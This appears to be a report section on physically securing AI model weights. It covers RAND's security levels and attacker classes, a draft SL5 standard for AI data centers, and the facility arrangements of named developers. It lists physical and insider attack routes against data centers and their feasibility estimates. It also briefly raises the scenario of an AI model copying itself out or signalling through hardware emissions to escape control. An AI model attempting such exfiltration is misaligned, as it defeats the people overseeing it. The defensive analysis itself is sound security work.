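PCI DSS and FedRAMP are more specific about buildings than SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but none of the four tests a building against a defined attacker. FedRAMP chooses a baseline according to the harm a breach could do, not the attacker's skill. The 2013 edition of NIST's catalog, which then included the baselines, listed insiders and "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers) among the things the baselines did not address, so an agency worried about them had to add its own controls.

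| Regime | Scope | Prescriptiveness | Site visit | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The system that management describes; landlords may be left out | Low: the company writes its own controls | Usual where the auditor tests physical controls, but often only at some sites | None defined |
| ISO 27001 | The management system named on the certificate | Low to medium: 14 physical controls, which the company selects and sizes by risk | A sample of sites | Whichever attackers the company's own risk assessment includes |
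| PCI DSS | Places and systems that handle card data | Highest: set rules and some fixed minimums, but with room for other methods | Usual, though the assessor may sample sites | None defined; in practice, thieves after card data |
| FedRAMP Rev5 | The cloud service an agency uses, including any building the provider runs | Medium to high: a fixed list of controls, with many values left to the provider | Needed to test locks and readers; none for controls inherited from another cloud | None defined; the baseline depends on the harm from a breach |

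## RAND's five security levels for model weights

Unlike the four audit regimes, RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, starts with kinds of attacker and works back to the defenses that should stop each one. People who work on AI security still use its vocabulary. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard takes the term "SL5" from it, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, assumed that most of the audience had read it.

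### How the researchers built the framework

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, although the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. None of these groups was made up of building security professionals, so the report's advice on buildings is probably based on less expertise than its advice on networks.

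The researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, from the interviews and published sources. They included a vector if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. Scores run from 1, a chance of at most 20 percent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 percent, in steps of 20 percentage points. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The researchers based each score on the rough center of opinion instead of calculating an average.

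RAND used the scores to help decide which defenses belong at each level, generally placing a defense in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters. An attack with a 15 percent chance of success could therefore count as infeasible. But if a state tried it in ten independent operations, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds, and its researchers also adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts.

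### Attackers and levels

Each security level (SL) corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND calls an operational capacity (OC).

| Attacker class | Approximate size of the operation | Typical attackers | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
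| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 |

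RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but it describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

RAND puts a dishonest technician in OC3, the same class as a crime syndicate, because the two cost about as much to defend against. She may have no budget, but her access makes up for it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a building can meet it without any plan to stop a technician from stealing the weights.

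### The physical attacks

Seven of the 38 vectors involve unauthorized physical access.

| Attack | What it involves | Example or assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to a sensitive machine | A break-in, or entry as a cleaner or repairman | Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank |
| Planted devices | An infected USB stick or cable left where an employee will find it | Malware reached the US Defense Department in 2008 from a device found in a parking lot |
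| Access to devices elsewhere | Laptops and phones in homes, hotels and airports | States often inspect travelers' devices at airports |
| Evasion of access control | Hacked cameras or electronic locks | Researchers copied hotel master keys through a flaw in a lock system |
| Defeat of hardware protection | Physical attacks on a protected chip | Difficult, but within reach of skilled states |
| Armed break-in | Trained intruders who may use violence | The 2007 robbery at the Chicago colocation site |
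| Military takeover | Soldiers who seize the site | The 2021 coup in Myanmar |

RAND argues that physical attacks can be less risky for the attacker than they look, because a capable organization can hire local criminals without revealing who it is. Encryption alone doesn't stop an intruder, who can leave a device or program on the machine to wait until an authorized user unlocks the data.

On the day of the coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers to break into data centers across the country, and they held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND considers a military takeover possible only for states and exceptionally large criminal organizations, and expects it to be extremely costly and to provoke retaliation. Fear of retaliation may deter a foreign army, but Myanmar's soldiers were acting in their own country, so the case is better evidence of the danger from a host government than from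 a foreign one. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret, but warns that companies will find their weights much harder to protect from intelligence services that use state power in their own country.

No commercial guard force can hold off an army, but a developer can choose which countries it sends its weights to and arrange to wipe the weights before soldiers reach the machines.

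Someone with a genuine badge is a likelier threat than a soldier. RAND lists ways of recruiting or pressuring people separately from physical attacks, under human intelligence, but they are also ways into a server hall. They received these feasibility scores:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or persuasion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
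| Placing a trained agent in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pressure on the organization, for example through an investor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access with the approval of the organization's leaders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

By these estimates, a crime syndicate has a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting closer to the weights through a bribe, but it usually cannot place its own agent. The scores are for an average technology company with SL1 defenses, so they overstate the danger at a site with good vetting and close supervision. They also count an attack as successful if it only brings the thief closer to the weights, as when a bribed guard opens one door but three more remain.

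### What each level asks of a building

Each level includes everything below it. The table lists the main physical requirements that each one adds.

| Level | New physical requirements |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights are mainly in the guarded data centers of standard cloud providers |
| SL2 | Guards; entry only for authorized people; restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from public areas to the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders; routine sweeps for unauthorized devices; physical penetration tests |
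| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems on every route; complete paper and digital records of access; no phones, laptops or other digital devices in or near the protected area |
| SL5 | Several armed guards; supervised access for everyone; frequent, rigorous inspection of every device; protection equal to that for the most sensitive classified intelligence |

#### SL1 and SL2

A developer can meet most of the physical requirements of the first two levels by renting cloud servers. RAND states that a standard cloud provider satisfies SL2's requirement for guards and authorized entry, though that statement doesn't cover visitor logs, which are a separate item. SL2 also requires weights to be stored only on servers, so researchers can't keep copies on laptops, which the data center's guards can't protect. The developer's offices need guards, cameras and alarms too.

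#### SL3

SL3 requires physical security to be provided by the AI developer or a high-end professional security service, not the building's owner. Weights stored in a cloud must be on a network reserved for sensitive data. RAND gives AWS GovCloud as a suitable example and standard AWS as an unsuitable one. The machines that hold the weights may not also run other customers' work.

The suggested intervals are hourly for intruder sweeps and monthly for device sweeps. A device planted at a random time would stay in place about two weeks on average. That may be long enough to capture a password or an encryption key, so monthly sweeps are useful mainly against forgotten or long-term devices.

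#### SL4

At SL4, the weights have to be in a "protected setup", which can be anything from a single machine to an entire data center. No one or two people should be able to reach it without further approval, so bribing two technicians would not be enough.

The setup must also resist eavesdropping and the simplest attacks through stray signals, which the US government's TEMPEST standards address. Many experts think such signals carry too little data to leak a whole model, but a spy could use them to steal the key that decrypts it. The machines therefore can't be visible through a window, stand near a thin wall shared with an untrusted space, or share a room with untrusted devices. Staff remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines and remove or block their USB ports.

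Another rule limits how much data can leave the setup over its network connections, and hardware such as low-capacity cables enforces it. RAND suggests a limit of, for example, 5 percent of the weights' total size per year, so a full copy would take 20 years to send out. But it advises developers to assume that a compressed or partial copy one-tenth the size of the full weights could still be dangerous, and that copy would take only two years. The limit should therefore be based on the smaller size. An effective limit gives a thief a much stronger reason to come to the building and carry out a drive.

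SL4 also calls for confidential computing, where available, with protection against physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that the versions on AI chips lacked this protection. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 showed that Intel's and AMD's server processors had a similar gap. A developer at SL4 should also have controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, among many other measures.

The researchers suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet the SL4 storage rules, though a "more boutique service" might. To meet them, any cloud provider would have to keep the developer's hardware in at least a separate room.

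#### SL5

At SL5, authorized people can work on the system only when another trusted, authorized person is present. Staff regularly inspect the devices, for example every week, for drill holes, hidden microphones and replaced cables. Overall protection must match that for US Top Secret intelligence, including the construction rules for a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room built for such material, but the developer doesn't need government accreditation.

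The weights must be either on a completely isolated network or inside sealed devices that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. At most 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, not counting weights inside a sealed device. At that rate, 60 percent of a one-terabyte model's weights could leave in a year, so this rule depends heavily on the people who have to approve each transfer.

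The rule for the sealed devices appears to contain a mistake. It requires "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption hardware that has only four levels, so an operator can't follow the rule as written.

### Two, four and eight independent layers

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the security team expects it to hold even if every other layer fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

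The number of layers rises because stronger attackers have more methods that defenders don't anticipate. A state may know of many "zero-days", which are software flaws that the manufacturer hasn't discovered. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting past each layer and the layers are independent, the attacker gets past two layers 25 percent of the time, four about 6 percent and eight about 0.4 percent.

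By this definition, doors that all rely on the same badge database count as a single layer. Insiders also limit how much extra layers can reduce risk. If the attacker has a 2 percent chance of recruiting someone who can get past every layer, the risk stays above 2 percent no matter how many layers the operator adds.

RAND doesn't name the eight layers or say how many should be physical, so two operators could both claim eight layers and have buildings with very different physical security.

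### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and their differences over SL3 were mostly about details. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Physical access and human intelligence were among the categories where opinions about feasibility varied most.

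If the first group is right, a developer that builds to SL5 wastes a great deal of money and slows its researchers needlessly. Even if the second group is right and OC5 operations always succeed, defenses that stop OC4 operations are still worth having, because the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

Many of the national security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a good reason to expect that published cases understate the danger, but outsiders can't check what the experts said.

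The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or impractical. The SL3 benchmark is a compromise that allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights if the output is limited, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to copy them. The experts generally agreed, however, that insiders are a serious risk.

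The benchmarks rest on these judgments, not on a test in which an OC3 team attacked an SL3 facility. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that claims to be "at SL3" is therefore giving its own assessment unless it explains who checked and how.

### What RAND has added since

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It saw no way to use off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary hardware did not exist, and developers would probably need help from the national security community.

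In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and a separate set of five levels. Their work did not change the rules for buildings that house model weights.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is much more optimistic about SL5. It proposes purpose-built facilities that would only run trained models, and claims that operators could build them today with proven technology. One of their main components is the data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because it has limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. An SL5 facility may therefore be feasible now for a small number of government users, but not necessarily for a public chatbot whose developer updates it often and serves millions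 of people over the internet.

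## The draft SL5 standard for AI facilities

RAND's highest security level, SL5, calls for a building as well protected as one that holds Top Secret intelligence, but RAND did not write a building specification. Thiergart and colleagues began one in March 2026 with version 0.1 of a draft standard. Commercial standards gave them little to build on. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that existing standards work well in ordinary data centers but do not define model weights as critical data. AI developers and operators therefore either treat AI halls like ordinary ones or improvise.

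### Who wrote the draft, and what it leaves out

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 and described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A small core team leads about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and colocation providers. The acknowledgments name senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though the people named don't necessarily endorse the whole text.

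The contributors worked in five groups, on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. No group was devoted to buildings, which may be why the draft borrows most of its physical requirements from US government rules.

The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Six months is far too short to design a chip or build a shielded hall. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that a company has to start years ahead, such as construction, hardware purchases and a vetting program. Later versions will add the rest, starting from the Defense Department's rules for classified cloud services. The draft leaves out some measures, such as armed guards, but that doesn't mean the Task Force considers them unnecessary.

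A web edition has followed, last updated on June 4, 2026, and still numbered version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, 2026). The building rules in the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* are the same as in March.

The draft standard assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is written mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, because a rival state would then have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the company's models. It also treats the models themselves as possible insiders that might try to copy themselves out, though this version has no measures specifically for that threat.

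### From the fence to the Red Zone

The draft standard's central requirement is that every system with network access to the protected information must be inside a hardened area called a Red Zone. A Black Zone has no network path to that information and can be in the same building as a Red Zone. Red Zones follow ICD 705, the US directive that governs SCIFs, and the technical standards under it. The requirement also applies outside data centers, so an office in San Francisco where researchers work with the protected systems would have to be a Red Zone.

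Under the draft, facilities should also have layers of security outside the Red Zone, such as a fence, access control at the building entrance and controlled areas around the zone. Their stated purpose is to increase the chance of detecting an intruder before he reaches the zone. The draft sets no crash rating for the fence and no minimum standoff distance, but it tells companies to consider these layers when they choose a site.

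The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form one continuous barrier. This rules out the open-topped mesh cages common in colocation and partitions that stop at a raised floor or false ceiling. Ducts, power lines and sprinkler pipes must pass through without weakening the barrier. Windows are prohibited unless a safety code requires them, in which case they can't open and must block radio signals and light.

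The barrier must also prevent people outside from understanding conversations inside. This matters in an office where people discuss research, but much less in a server hall, where the fans are loud and conversations wouldn't reveal the weights.

A Red Zone needs radio-frequency shielding to meet the TEMPEST requirements. The shielding keeps the equipment's stray signals inside. Power conditioning smooths the electricity supply, because a chip's power use varies with its work and a spy with access to the power line could learn something from the variations. All equipment must be wired, and wireless parts must be disabled or removed.

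The draft also bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones. The ban is part of a control mainly about video conferencing, and it makes no exception for security cameras. Microsoft, by contrast, films the front and back of every rack. A later version should say whether wired security cameras are allowed, since they would probably do more good than harm in a room where the main danger is a technician tampering with the hardware.

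### Five minutes or fifteen

Red Zones need sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside. How quickly someone has to respond to an alarm depends on how the company stores the protected material:

- **Closed storage** means that the material is locked in government-approved containers when nobody is there. Responders have 15 minutes.
- **Open storage** means that it is accessible outside such containers. Responders have 5 minutes.

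These categories were designed for rooms that hold paper and removable disks, and the draft doesn't specify which one applies to a rack of servers. A server running a model holds the weights in memory and can't be put away at night, so the five-minute limit presumably applies.

The five-minute response limit is hard to meet on a large campus. A guard moving at 2 meters per second covers 600 meters in that time, so guards would need vehicles or posts close to each Red Zone. A Red Zone in a city office would probably need its own guards, since a company can't count on the police to arrive that fast.

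Five minutes may be enough for an intruder who only wants to plant a device. The circuit board that researchers used in 2026 to attack server memory takes minutes to install. An operator should therefore inspect the machines after any unexplained alarm, even if the guards find no intruder and nothing missing.

### Three controls on people and signals

In its section on physical protection, the draft adds three controls from NIST's catalog, none of which is in any FedRAMP baseline.

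The first, PE-3(8), requires an access control vestibule at every entrance and exit of a Red Zone, with several authentication factors and sensors that detect a second person. None of the three hyperscalers publicly claims to do this on all its server floors. The second, PE-19(1), makes the TEMPEST measures mandatory.

PE-2(3) changes daily work the most. Only people with SenL-5, the company's highest clearance, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and employees one clearance level down, must stay with a SenL-5 escort, and the company must log what they do.

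The two-person rule is meant to stop dishonest technicians, who can pass badge and iris checks. How well it works depends on how the pairs are formed. Suppose 20 people hold SenL-5 and a foreign service has recruited two of them. If the company picks pairs at random, the chance that a given pair consists of those two is 1 in 190. If employees choose their own shifts, the two can sign up together. NIST suggests rotating the people who jointly approve sensitive commands, which would help here too. The second person also has to understand the work, or she won't notice that her colleague has installed the wrong part.

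### Weight Enclaves

The Red Zones contain a network with no outside connections. The Weight Enclaves are inside that network and contain the machines that work directly with the weights of the most sensitive models. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in the enclaves, so researchers can't open a programming session there to experiment, as many are used to doing.

Under the draft standard, hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave over the network, as at RAND's SL4. The draft doesn't specify a numerical limit, so each company has to work one out from the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

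The draft standard requires each enclave to be in a single facility and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. A company must carry models between enclaves on encrypted drives. This makes the doors, the loading dock and the courier more important to security, because drives containing weights would leave the building for legitimate reasons.

Any cable that carries enclave traffic out of a Red Zone needs a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft extends it to encrypted traffic, a sensible precaution against a state that might break the encryption or steal the key. For links between distant sites, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

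The racks in an enclave need their own shielding in addition to the shielding around the zone. The specification is 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of 10 billion. Thiergart and colleagues include this requirement partly because they worry that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside.

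#### Tamper-protected chips

Shielding and conduit don't help against someone who opens the server, so the draft also requires AI accelerators, the chips that run the models, to resist physical attack. The protection has to cover every part where data is unencrypted during computation, including the compute cores and the memory. A chip that detects tampering might erase its contents.

Accelerators must also control access to their own memory, so that the rest of the server can't read it even if an attacker controls the server's software. This addresses the weakness behind the 2025 attack on NVIDIA's attestation, which went through the server's CPU. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the CPU for memory isolation. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require customers to trust the CPU.

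Before accepting a delivery, a company must test a sample of the accelerators to check that these features work. The draft also calls for companies to physically inspect critical hardware, using methods such as X-rays, before use and periodically afterwards. A small sample will probably miss a single altered chip.

### Why it is hard to add later, and what it costs

A company can replace badge readers over a weekend, but adding a radio shield to a finished hall is much harder. The shield works only if it is continuous, so builders would have to treat every wall, door, pipe and cable opening, probably after moving out servers that are earning revenue. The existing building may also be too close to a public road or share its power and cooling with other tenants. Security features in chips are even harder to add later, because they have to be in the design before manufacturing starts.

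Late planning already causes problems at ordinary data centers. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade group, found that builders who put security equipment in the wrong place face costly rework. The association (2026) now wants security staff involved before a company buys land or signs a lease. Both documents concern conventional security, but a mistake in a shielded enclosure would presumably cost more to fix.

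MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines defenses against hidden channels that can be added after a data center is built. These defenses are intended for verifying international agreements on AI, not for turning a commercial hall into a Red Zone.

Thiergart and colleagues give no cost figures, so any estimate of the total would be a guess, but the sources of the cost are easier to identify.

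Shielding, soundproofing, vestibules and alarmed conduit all raise construction costs. The total depends heavily on how much of the site has to be a Red Zone, so a company that could confine its enclaves to one hall would pay far less than one that had to shield a whole campus.

An AI rack can draw 100 kilowatts or more, and a shielded one has to release the resulting heat without leaking signals. Narrow metal honeycomb vents can let air through while blocking signals, but they restrict the flow, and every pipe for liquid cooling is another opening to seal.

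Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for vacations and illness. Each of them needs the highest clearance. The two-person rule therefore makes each insider less dangerous but gives a spy more cleared people to recruit.

Lost research time may be the largest drawback. In her 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart warned that the strict separation of information usual in US classified programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. The draft's remote Red Zones reasonably address the second problem, but they also add offices that a spy can attack.

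### What the authors have not settled

The draft SL5 standard acknowledges that several requirements are undecided. It leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, which TEMPEST classification Red Zones should have, and how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several zones share. These choices would greatly change the price, so a company that wants to start building now has to make guesses that could be expensive.

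A company also has to decide how much of ICD 705 to apply, depending on whether it wants only to prevent the theft of weights and keys or also to prevent sabotage, the theft of research ideas and escape by an AI. The draft doesn't list the rules for either case, so two companies could build quite different rooms and both claim to follow it. According to the draft, ICD 705 may also need an update for AI data centers. The draft relies on the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), while the Security Industry Association (2026) dates a modernization of ICD 705 to January 2025.

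Accreditation is a more serious problem. A government body accredits a SCIF, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. Internal approval alone probably doesn't, because a security officer will find it hard to reject a building their employer has spent heavily on. Even a SOC 2 report, which has its own limits, comes from an outside accountant.

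Private vetting has a similar weakness. The draft has five sensitivity levels, and everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's clearance form. At the top two levels, the company also interviews employees and their references, and it rescreens SenL-5 holders every 13 months. But it can use only sources lawfully open to a private employer, which are poorly suited to catching an agent whose background an intelligence service has had years to prepare. RAND's experts gave such a service a better than 80 percent chance of placing an agent at an average technology company.

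Government clearances aren't an easy substitute. Thiergart said in her talk that they take too long for the AI industry, which also depends on many people who are not US citizens. The draft's list of unresolved issues includes vetting standards for non-citizens and whether state laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring the draft requires.

The government may provide some help. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, including by helping with vetting. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further, proposing a national effort to reach SL5.

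The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists whether any long-distance network link can be secure against a leading state. If none can, a company might have to train each model at one site, which would favor a few enormous campuses over many smaller ones. Thiergart's team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers with AI companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*. This work should settle some of the open questions better than more drafting would.

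### RAND's more restricted design

RAND avoids many of these problems in its August 2026 report on secure inference data centers by limiting the facility to inference, which means running trained models rather than training them. Because nobody develops models inside, researchers don't need access, and the software can stay unchanged.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts linked by one-way data diodes. Engineers check the rules for each exchange with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified. RAND wants this discipline applied from the initial concept down to the circuits, with no features the facility doesn't need. A diode controls the direction of data but not its content, so the channel that carries the model's answers out needs other protection. A proof doesn't cover a component whose hardware someone has altered, which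 is one reason to restrict physical access.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation from earlier in the year, Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) give more of the reasoning behind this kind of facility. To work out how to protect an AI data center from a state, they listed the steps the facility had to perform, cut as many as they could, and only then decided what constraints the remaining ones needed. Their design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and as few people on site as possible. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside", which directly challenges the approach in the SL5 draft.

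The facility described in the draft standard can also tolerate delays and interruptions, which makes it easier to keep people out. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers and 5 percent of them fail each year. Repairing each one promptly would take almost 500 visits a year. Quarterly repairs would reduce that to four visits, which the company can supervise closely, but would leave an average of about 60 servers, or 0.6 percent of the total, out of service.

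| | SL5 draft | RAND's secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Work done inside | Training, research and internal use of models | Running trained models |
| Software | Changes after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Connections | None to outside networks; encrypted links between the company's own sites | Limited, through one-way data diodes |
| People | Cleared staff in pairs, at data centers and remote offices | Restricted physical access |
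| Main unsolved problem | Vetting and supervising many insiders without stopping research | Usefulness to anyone who needs frequent updates or constant connections |

RAND's claim that operators could build such a facility today is plausible, since data diodes and formal methods are established technologies. But RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so the claim applies to the available components, not to a finished, tested facility.

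The two designs suit different stages of a model's life cycle. RAND's facility could protect a finished model for a government agency, but it would not stop a spy from stealing the weights during training. The SL5 draft covers training but allows no publicly accessible systems on the facility's network.

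## Where frontier model weights are kept, and who has promised what

Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a leading state's top-priority operations. Developers keep the weights of these systems in commercial data centers, many of which are owned by other companies. Whether developers can keep their security promises therefore depends partly on companies that have not made the same promises.

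### Who owns and runs the buildings

Anthropic's arrangements for running its Claude models are well documented and changing quickly. It has long rented computing power from cloud providers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers from the many cloud regions offering Claude that Claude's weights are in a large number of ordinary data centers. The inference is plausible but indirect, because the number of regions doesn't give the number of buildings. A provider can offer a model in one region and run it in another.

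Anthropic is now setting up its own data centers, though it may lease rather than own the buildings. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion plan to build sites in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a neocloud. By June 2026 it had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centers with a combined capacity of over 1 gigawatt, which it planned to operate itself, according to Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure empire* reports internal discussions about securing at least 10 gigawatts over several years.

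Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reported that the Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would fund and own new sites and rent them to Anthropic. A lease can give the owners' representatives a right to visit, though they may never send anyone into a server hall. RAND lists pressure through an investor among the ways to get closer to model weights.

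Physical security depends more on who operates a building than on who owns it. At a site it operates, Anthropic can choose the guards and decide who gets a badge. Its job advertisement *Data Center Security Engineer* shows that it has a global team for this work, but doesn't show what security measures it has installed.

The other large developers range from near-complete control of their buildings to heavy dependence on partners:

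- **Google** runs its models mainly in data centers that it operates itself, so the developer is also the company that sets the rules at the door. It applies its own access controls where it rents space.
- **xAI** uses the Colossus sites in Tennessee. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, which now owns xAI.
- **Meta** has long built its own campuses, but in October 2025 it announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to own its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Meta leases the buildings and also manages the property, so outside money hasn't removed it from daily control.
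- **OpenAI** relies mostly on partners. The Decoder lists a 4.5-gigawatt agreement with Oracle, a cloud provider. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle runs the computers and OpenAI uses them.

### Two sites compared

These arrangements can differ a lot, even among Anthropic's own suppliers. AWS runs a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Anthropic has also signed a $35 billion cloud deal with Lambda, an Nvidia-backed neocloud, for a site of about 350 megawatts that Hut 8 is developing in Texas, according to Bloomberg's sources as relayed in insider.gr's *Deal 35 δισ. δολαρίων για Anthropic και Lambda*.

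| Physical role | New Carlisle, Indiana | Hut 8 site, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Develops the site | AWS | Hut 8 |
| Provides the computing service | AWS | Lambda |
| Uses the computers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Hires the guards and issues badges | Presumably AWS | Not public; Hut 8, Lambda or a contractor could do it |
| Company that Anthropic can hold to a contract | AWS | Lambda |

In July, Hut 8 announced a 15-year, $19.6 billion lease with an unnamed customer that has an investment-grade credit rating, according to insider.gr. If the lease is for the same Texas site and the customer isn't Lambda, there is another company between the landlord and the developer.

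At New Carlisle, Anthropic can negotiate guards, vetting and access logs with the company that controls them, but in Texas it may have to persuade Lambda to demand them from Hut 8. Anthropic has also agreed to spend $45 billion on computing power at a West Virginia campus owned by Nscale, another neocloud. It therefore has to check the guards and procedures of several companies.

### Servers running beside a building site

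Large AI campuses often open in stages. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that the first part of Abilene was running, while crews were still working on other buildings. New Carlisle also seems to have grown while in use, since it overtook Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's ranking within about two months.

Anthropic expected its Fluidstack sites to open throughout 2026 and to create about 2,400 construction jobs and 800 permanent ones. That is three builders for every permanent employee, though not all at the same time or place. Builders are hard to vet because many work for subcontractors and stay only a few weeks. They also have good reasons to carry tools, open walls and bring in large vehicles, which would look suspicious elsewhere on a campus.

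An operator can reduce this risk by giving the construction site its own gate, fence and badges, and by searching a finished hall for hidden devices before the servers arrive. The search matters because a spy on the building crew could plant a device in a wall months before there are any weights to steal.

Building data centers quickly makes it harder to include precautions such as shielding and continuous walls. Anthropic has signed $530 billion of data center leasing deals and is pressing its partners to deliver sooner, according to The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*. These precautions are hard to add to a finished hall, so decisions made during this rush could limit the buildings' security for the length of a 15-year lease.

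### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's main security promise is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. Anthropic describes the original idea as a set of commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. One set of safeguards is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is not the same as RAND's SL3.

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states the security goal as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", where "most attackers" has a specific meaning.

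| Included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorists | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new attacks |
| Corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders |
| Employees who pose a "basic" insider risk | Insiders working for a state |
| State-sponsored campaigns that use broad, untargeted methods | State-sponsored programs that target Anthropic specifically |

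Anthropic broadened its exclusion of insiders in the same month. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates.

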